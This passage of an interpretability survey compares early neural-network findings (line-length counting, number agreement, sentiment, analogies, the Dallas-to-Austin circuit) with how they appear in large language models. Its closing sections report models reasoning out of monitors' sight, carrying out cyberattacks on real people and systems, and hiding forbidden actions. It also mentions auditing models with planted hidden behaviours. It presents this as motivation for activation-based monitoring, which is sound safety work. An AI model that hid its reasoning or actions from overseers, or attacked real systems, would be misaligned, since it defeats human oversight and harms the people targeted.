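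Some researchers doubted that readable neurons would change much, even if Cammarata was right about them. In an MIT Technology Review article summarised by *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts considered the essay little more than a hunch. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture of interpretability, and Jacob Hilton said it gave the public an unrealistic impression of the field. Cammarata told the magazine that some people had taken the claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

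The connections between neurons are a specific reason for this caution. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, about 459,000 in all, and they all write to a running total with only 4,096 coordinates, so their vectors cannot all be at right angles. Linsefors gives this greater need for compression as a further reason to expect superposition in the running total but not in the neurons. Another reason is that VPD, a method for splitting a model's weights into components, found fewer working components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If each layer had more functions than neurons, VPD should have found more components than neurons.

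Superposition in the running total would be a problem even if every neuron had exactly one meaning. When one neuron adds a vector w to the total and a later neuron's gate reads the total with weights g, the connection between them has strength w · g. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.016, so even unrelated neurons are slightly connected. If 1,000 unrelated neurons are each active at a strength of 1, and all the vectors have length 1, their combined effect on a later gate would typically be about 0.5 in size, as large as the effect of one equally active neuron with a real connection of strength 0.5.

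Turner and colleagues call such accidental connections interference weights. They studied them between autoencoder features rather than neurons, but the difficulty is the same, because a large weight can make two parts appear to work together when they are never active in the same text. They note that many of the weights between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens for this reason. Reading circuits from weights, as Olah and colleagues did with cars and wheels, is therefore harder in a language model than labelling its neurons. Tracing activity on text, as Goodfire did, avoids many of these false connections but covers only the text someone has run through the model.

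Neurons can be useful without a complete account of the circuits. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the running total, then tested them on safety tasks. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' vectors to the running total steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had deliberately altered. Explainable AI researchers had found this kind of practical result lacking in the work on image units.

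Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards practical tasks of this kind. Its long-term aim had been to break networks into components people can interpret and to explain how these produce behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text reveals less. A monitor would then have to use the model's internal activations. Neurons have an advantage here because they can be used without first training a dictionary or labelling examples.

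## Which early findings reappeared in large language models

Large language models, like the earlier small networks, have to end lines in the right place, match verbs to their subjects and recognise the tone of a review, so researchers can compare how the two do these things. An early finding can carry over in its content (what the network represents), in its form (one unit, several units or a direction) and in the method that revealed it. The content mostly carried over, but the form usually changed because a transformer stores and moves information differently from a recurrent network.

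### Line length on a curve

The line-length cell that Karpathy and colleagues found in 2015 started each line at a high value and declined until the next line break. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks line length. The task is harder for Claude because it reads tokens of different lengths and isn't given their character counts. It has to count the characters since the last line break, infer the line width from earlier lines and work out whether the next word will fit.

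The researchers removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and added new ones at line widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a passage, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

To find out how, Gurnee and colleagues used a dictionary of 10 million features, similar to those that sparse autoencoders learn. Ten of the features tracked the number of characters so far. Each responded to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and for most counts two were active at once. They compare these features to the curve detectors in InceptionV1, whose preferred orientations overlap in the same way.

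The ten features roughly describe a simpler structure. When the researchers averaged the model's running total for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a single twisting curve. Six directions captured 95% of the variation among the averages. To read the count, a person has to find the position along the curve.

A linear formula applied to the running total predicted the count almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985 (1 is perfect), but this kind of test would not have revealed that the count lies along a curve. For example, if a model stored the count n as the point (n/100, sin(n/10)), a formula that read only the first coordinate would recover n exactly, although the points lie on a wave. Gurnee and colleagues had begun with linear formulas of this kind and made little progress until they used the dictionary features to identify which quantities to look for.

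The curve is useful because of how the model compares the count with the line width. Attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that determine which earlier positions to take information from, make this comparison. A head scores an earlier position by taking the dot product of two vectors, one from the current position and one from the earlier position. In an invented example, if the model stored the count c and the width k as plain numbers, the score would be c × k. If it instead stored each number n as a point on a unit circle, at an angle of 2n degrees, and the head turned the count by 10 degrees before comparing, the score would be cos(2(c + 5 − k)°).

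| Count | Width | Characters left | Score with plain numbers | Score on the circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 50 | 5 | 2,250 | 1.00 |
| 95 | 100 | 5 | 9,500 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 100 | 40 | 6,000 | 0.34 |

If the character count and line width are plain numbers, no threshold separates lines that are about to end from other lines. On the circle, the score peaks when five characters are left, whatever the width. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that work like this. The heads rotate the curve for the count until it lines up with the curve for the width at a small offset, and they attend to the previous line break when the end of the line is near.

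On a plain circle, the score would fall only from 1 to 0.9994 when six characters are left instead of five, which is too little to separate the two counts well. The extra bends in the model's curve keep neighbouring counts further apart. The model also combines several heads with different offsets, because one head alone gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters.

Karpathy and colleagues did not test whether their network used the line-length cell. The evidence is much better for the large language model. Removing the six directions substantially damaged its predictions only where a line break came next. In one passage with 42 characters on the current line, the researchers replaced the part of the running total that represented 42 with the average for other counts, which changed whether the model ended the line.

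In records of changes to software, some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@", which separates sections. The researchers predicted that inserting "@@" into ordinary prose would divert these heads' attention and disrupt the prediction of a line break, and it did. Of the 180 two-character strings they tried, most had only a moderate effect, and the few that disrupted the prediction badly were mostly symbols from computer code.

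Claude therefore also tracks its position in the line, but it does not use a single cell to do so. An LSTM has to update its memory at every step, so a cell that decays steadily is a natural counter. A transformer can instead look back at the previous line break, and Claude spreads the counting over many heads. Five heads in the first layer gave an estimate with an R² of 0.93, which rose to 0.97 with 11 heads across the first two layers. Gurnee and colleagues did not know how the model combines earlier lines into one estimate of the line width.

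Researchers have found similar curves elsewhere, though not for everything a model might count. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for curves representing bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers in two Gemma models and one Qwen model. They found curves when the model could work out the quantity from nearby tokens. Representations were messier for quantities that required combining information across positions or extracting meaning. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that autoencoder features in open models also peak at particular positions in a line, but that automatically written labels often fail to describe their role in counting.

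### Number agreement in about a hundred neurons

Lakretz and colleagues studied an English LSTM in which two cells carried a subject's number (singular or plural) across the words before its verb. Arora and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on neuron circuits, tested Llama 3.1 8B on the same kind of sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars have". They paired each sentence with one whose subject and verb had the opposite number ("The secretary near the cars has"). They used 300 pairs of each of four sentence types to select neurons and 40 other pairs to test them.

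Switching off every neuron in turn, as Lakretz and colleagues did with 1,300 units, would be slow in a model with about 459,000. Arora and colleagues estimated each neuron's effect instead. Let m be the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. A neuron's estimated effect is

(a − a′) × ∂m/∂a,

where a is its activation on the sentence and a′ its activation on the partner sentence. If a neuron's activation is 3 for a plural subject and 1 for a singular one, and each unit of activation raises m by 0.2, its estimated effect is 0.4.

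They then kept the neurons with the largest effects and fixed all the others at their average activations. The result is the circuit's faithfulness,

(m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none),

where m_full is the intact model's result and m_none the result with every neuron fixed. As an invented example, take an intact model that favours "have" by 4 points, a model with all neurons fixed that favours it by 0.5, and a circuit that favours it by 3.65. Faithfulness is 3.15/3.5, or 0.9. The researchers also ran the opposite test, fixing only the neurons in the circuit. If the rest of the model then favours "have" by just 0.85 points, the score is 0.35/3.5, or 0.1, and little of the ability lies outside the circuit.

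About 200 neurons brought the first score close to 1 and the second close to 0. Arora and colleagues conclude that a circuit of roughly a hundred neurons is enough to control the model's behaviour on this task. They counted a neuron separately at each position in the sentence, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller.

Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were about the same size as circuits made of neurons. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders, and Arora and colleagues traced the difference to two choices. Those studies had used "neurons" to mean the coordinates of the vector that an MLP layer adds to the running total. Nothing ties a concept to one of those coordinates, and the same is true of word2vec. Using the activations inside the layer, where a non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating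 each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap. The autoencoders had an advantage in this comparison, because their circuits could include the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reproduce.

Number agreement thus still depends on a tiny fraction of the network, but no longer on two cells with obvious roles. The test measured the neurons' combined effect, so it does not show that each neuron has its own meaning. It also left the attention layers working, and they carry information from the subject to the verb, which was the main function of the LSTM's number cells.

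The connections are also much harder to follow in Llama than in the LSTM. In the LSTM, one unit's weights to two memory cells explained when those cells held their value. In Llama, keeping just over 80% of the effect took about 100,000 connections among the most important neurons. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that such circuits still have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Sentiment as a direction

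The sentiment neuron was one unit out of 4,096 in a network trained on reviews. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Curt Tigges, Oskar Hollinsworth and others looked for sentiment in transformers trained on general text. They wrote simple film reviews such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it" and recorded the model's running total at the adjective. The most basic of their five methods subtracts the average for negative adjectives from the average for positive ones:

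g = mean(positive) − mean(negative).

In GPT-2 Small, the directions that the five methods found had cosines of 0.73 to 0.99 with one another, compared with at most 0.024 with a random direction. None of the directions was concentrated in a few coordinates. The same content therefore reappeared, but as a direction spread across many coordinates instead of a single unit. This change is smaller than it sounds, since a single unit is also a direction.

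To test whether models use the direction, the researchers paired positive and negative phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which Radford and colleagues had also used. They ran Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, on one phrase and replaced only the activation's value along the sentiment direction with the value from the other phrase. The table shows how often this reversed the model's answer.

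| How they found the direction | Simple invented reviews | Phrases from real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| By training it to make such swaps work | 100% | 53.5% |
| By four simpler methods | 73–86% | 12–17% |
| At random | 0% | 0.6% |

The direction is clearly better than chance in both cases, but the simpler methods lose most of their effect on real reviews. The researchers warn that a direction trained to make swaps work may fit the test sentences too closely, or push the model into states it would not otherwise reach. Directions that look almost identical on simple sentences can evidently perform differently on other text.

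In a larger model, Pythia-2.8B, the researchers removed the sentiment direction at every layer and position. They used only reviews that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%, and it fell to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76%. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%. Donnelly and Roegiest did not run such a test on the sentiment neuron, so the evidence that these transformers need the direction is stronger than the evidence that the review network needed its neuron.

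Much of the sentiment information was at commas, although a comma has no sentiment of its own. Removing the direction only there lowered accuracy by 18 points, or 36% of the accuracy above chance. The model apparently uses punctuation to store a summary of the preceding phrase. In short stories about people who love or hate parties, altering the information at the commas had almost as much effect as altering the phrases (37% and 38%). When the researchers inserted 22 unrelated tokens after each statement, altering the full stops had about 15% more effect than altering the statements.

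OpenAI had noticed that the sentiment neuron also shifted at the ends of phrases. A recurrent network has to keep a summary of the phrase in its current hidden state. A transformer can store the summary at an earlier token, such as a comma, and look it up later, so finding it requires knowing the token's position as well as the direction in activation space.

Researchers have since moved from positive and negative tone to particular emotions. *When Emotion Descriptors Fail* describes work by Wang and others on "emotion circuits", the attention heads and neurons that help to produce emotional language. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) investigated why language models sometimes appear to have emotional reactions, and found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They steered the model with vectors for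 particular emotions, much as Radford and colleagues had steered text by fixing the value of the sentiment neuron. Such vectors may help explain what a model does, but neither they nor the sentiment neuron are evidence that a model feels anything.

### Analogies and the linear representation hypothesis

In 2023 Kiho Park and others at the University of Chicago separated three meanings of the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that language models represent concepts as directions. For grammatical gender or sex, they amount to the following:

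- The offset from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the offset from "man" to "woman".
- A weighted sum of the model's activations shows whether the text is about a man or a woman.
- Adding a fixed vector makes the model more likely to write "queen" where it would have written "king", without changing unrelated properties.

Word2vec mainly provided evidence for parallel offsets. A language model can also provide evidence of the last kind, as in the sentiment experiments, because its later layers use the vector. Researchers need to distinguish these meanings because one can hold without another. For example, a weighted sum predicts Claude's character count very well, even though the count does not lie along a single direction.

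Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick found the closest counterpart to the analogies in 2023. They gave models with between 124 million and 176 billion weights examples of a relation, such as countries and their capitals, and tracked how the answer formed across layers. In several tasks, the model first represented the country, and an MLP layer then added a vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in another context could turn a different country into its capital. Models also used this mechanism to put verbs in the past tense and to capitalize words, but not when they could copy the answer from the prompt.

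This is better evidence than the original word2vec analogies in one important respect, because the language models did the addition themselves as part of answering, whereas a researcher did it for word2vec. The content, the form and the arithmetic all carried over, at least for some relations.

A straight direction suits a property with two ends, such as sentiment, but some properties do not fit on a line. The months of the year form a loop, and no straight line can place December next to January without separating other neighbours. Gurnee and colleagues cite other work that found curved arrangements for months, colours, dates and the years of the twentieth century, and a helix for numbers. These cases rule out the claim that every property is one direction, but they are compatible with a broader version in which a property may occupy several directions and the model's running total is the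 sum of such parts.

### A circuit from Dallas to Austin

In 2020 Olah and colleagues explained a car detector by the window and wheel units that feed it. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including one for naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A model can reach "Austin" by identifying the state as Texas and then recalling its capital, or by memorising a direct link between Dallas and Austin. The researchers found features for Texas between the question and the answer. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which suggests that it used the intermediate step.

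They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates what MLP layers compute. Arora and colleagues repeated the analysis with ordinary neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and wrote 50 questions of the same kind. For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons with a large estimated effect on the answer. From these they picked 23 whose automatically written descriptions looked especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups:

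| Group | Neurons | A description from the group |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | mainly Houston |
| Texas | 2 | not given |
| Say a capital | 4 | mentions "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | words ending in "un" |

These groups match the ones that Lindsey and others had found in Claude. But some labels are so loose that a person who saw only "mainly Houston" and "words ending in 'un'" would hardly guess that the neurons help a model connect Dallas to Austin. Picking neurons with meaningful descriptions also made the expected groups easier to find, and the explanation leaves out the other 234 influential neurons. The agreement between the two models is therefore only modest evidence for the claim in *Zoom In* that similar circuits form in different networks.

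The interventions are more convincing. Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations in each group by a constant between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", this changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted the group's label. For example, suppressing the Texas neurons led the model to name the capitals of other states. They could choose the most suitable constant for each group, which gave every label several chances to look right. But they also varied the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron across all 50 questions, and in most of them this could change the answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

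Early circuits carried over in part, since groups of readable units still do recognisable jobs, but the method of studying them changed more. In InceptionV1, the weights from wheel detectors to car detectors are the same for every photograph, so researchers could read them directly. In a transformer, attention connects different positions depending on the text. Arora and colleagues traced each circuit on a particular question and held its attention pattern fixed, so their circuit shows what the neurons contribute to the answer "Austin" but not why an attention head attended to "Dallas". The line-counting study did explain where its heads attended, but it dealt with one narrow skill in which every quantity was easy to measure.

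### Readable features in random transformers

Several of these studies relied on dictionaries or automatic descriptions, both of which can make a network seem more understandable than it is. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They also trained autoencoders on copies of these models that had learned nothing about language because their weights were random.

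For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote a description and then used it to judge whether highlighted words in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. The scores for the trained and random versions of the largest Pythia model overlapped, while those for the smallest differed more clearly. Other common measures of an autoencoder's quality were also often similar for the two versions.

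One version of the experiment suggests why. Scores fell almost to chance only when the researchers gave a token a new random vector each time it appeared. In an ordinary random network, a word always starts with the same vector, so an autoencoder can easily find a feature that responds to that word. Saying that such a feature "responds to the word 'harbour'" would be true and precise, but it would describe the text rather than anything the network had learned.

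Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the activation that falls on token i. With logarithms to base 2, a feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features there stood for more abstract things. In the random models, it was usually lower and did not rise in this way.

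The result is a serious objection to treating a high description score as proof that a feature reveals something learned. It also applies to Goodfire's test, in which a judge separated activating passages from random text, since a neuron that responded to a single word would pass easily. The objection is much weaker against the studies of number agreement, sentiment and capitals, because their main evidence was that changing activations changed the model's answers, and a random network doesn't have these abilities to begin with.

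### Present-day safety uses

Gurnee and colleagues warn that this kind of geometric analysis takes a lot of researcher time and may be hard to apply to concepts less easily measured than line length. They call for automatic methods to find such structures. Fully decomposing a large model would require similar analysis of a vast number of skills, most of them harder to test.

Interpretability teams have meanwhile changed what they work on. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and others, describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making AI safe. The team now judges its progress by experimental results on those problems.

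Anthropic's team made a similar change, partly because models' written reasoning now reveals less. As Lindsey reported on December 3, 2026, Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team is therefore working on ways to detect bad intentions or other misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words.

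Another reason is that models have already done things that need investigating. Lindsey mentions cyberattacks on real people and systems, and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was representing when it acted and which parts of the situation influenced it. The team also wants to anticipate how training will affect a model's behaviour. It continues to do basic research on how models think and generalise, though no longer only by breaking them into small parts.

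A partial explanation can be enough for these purposes. An investigator can find out whether a model recognised that a target was real without knowing how the model counts characters. Shone and Dunlap, for example, used individual neurons to study methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. When interpretability researchers investigate incidents, they also return to the first question on Gunning's list for explainable AI, "Why did you do that?", but they now look for the answer in the model's activations.
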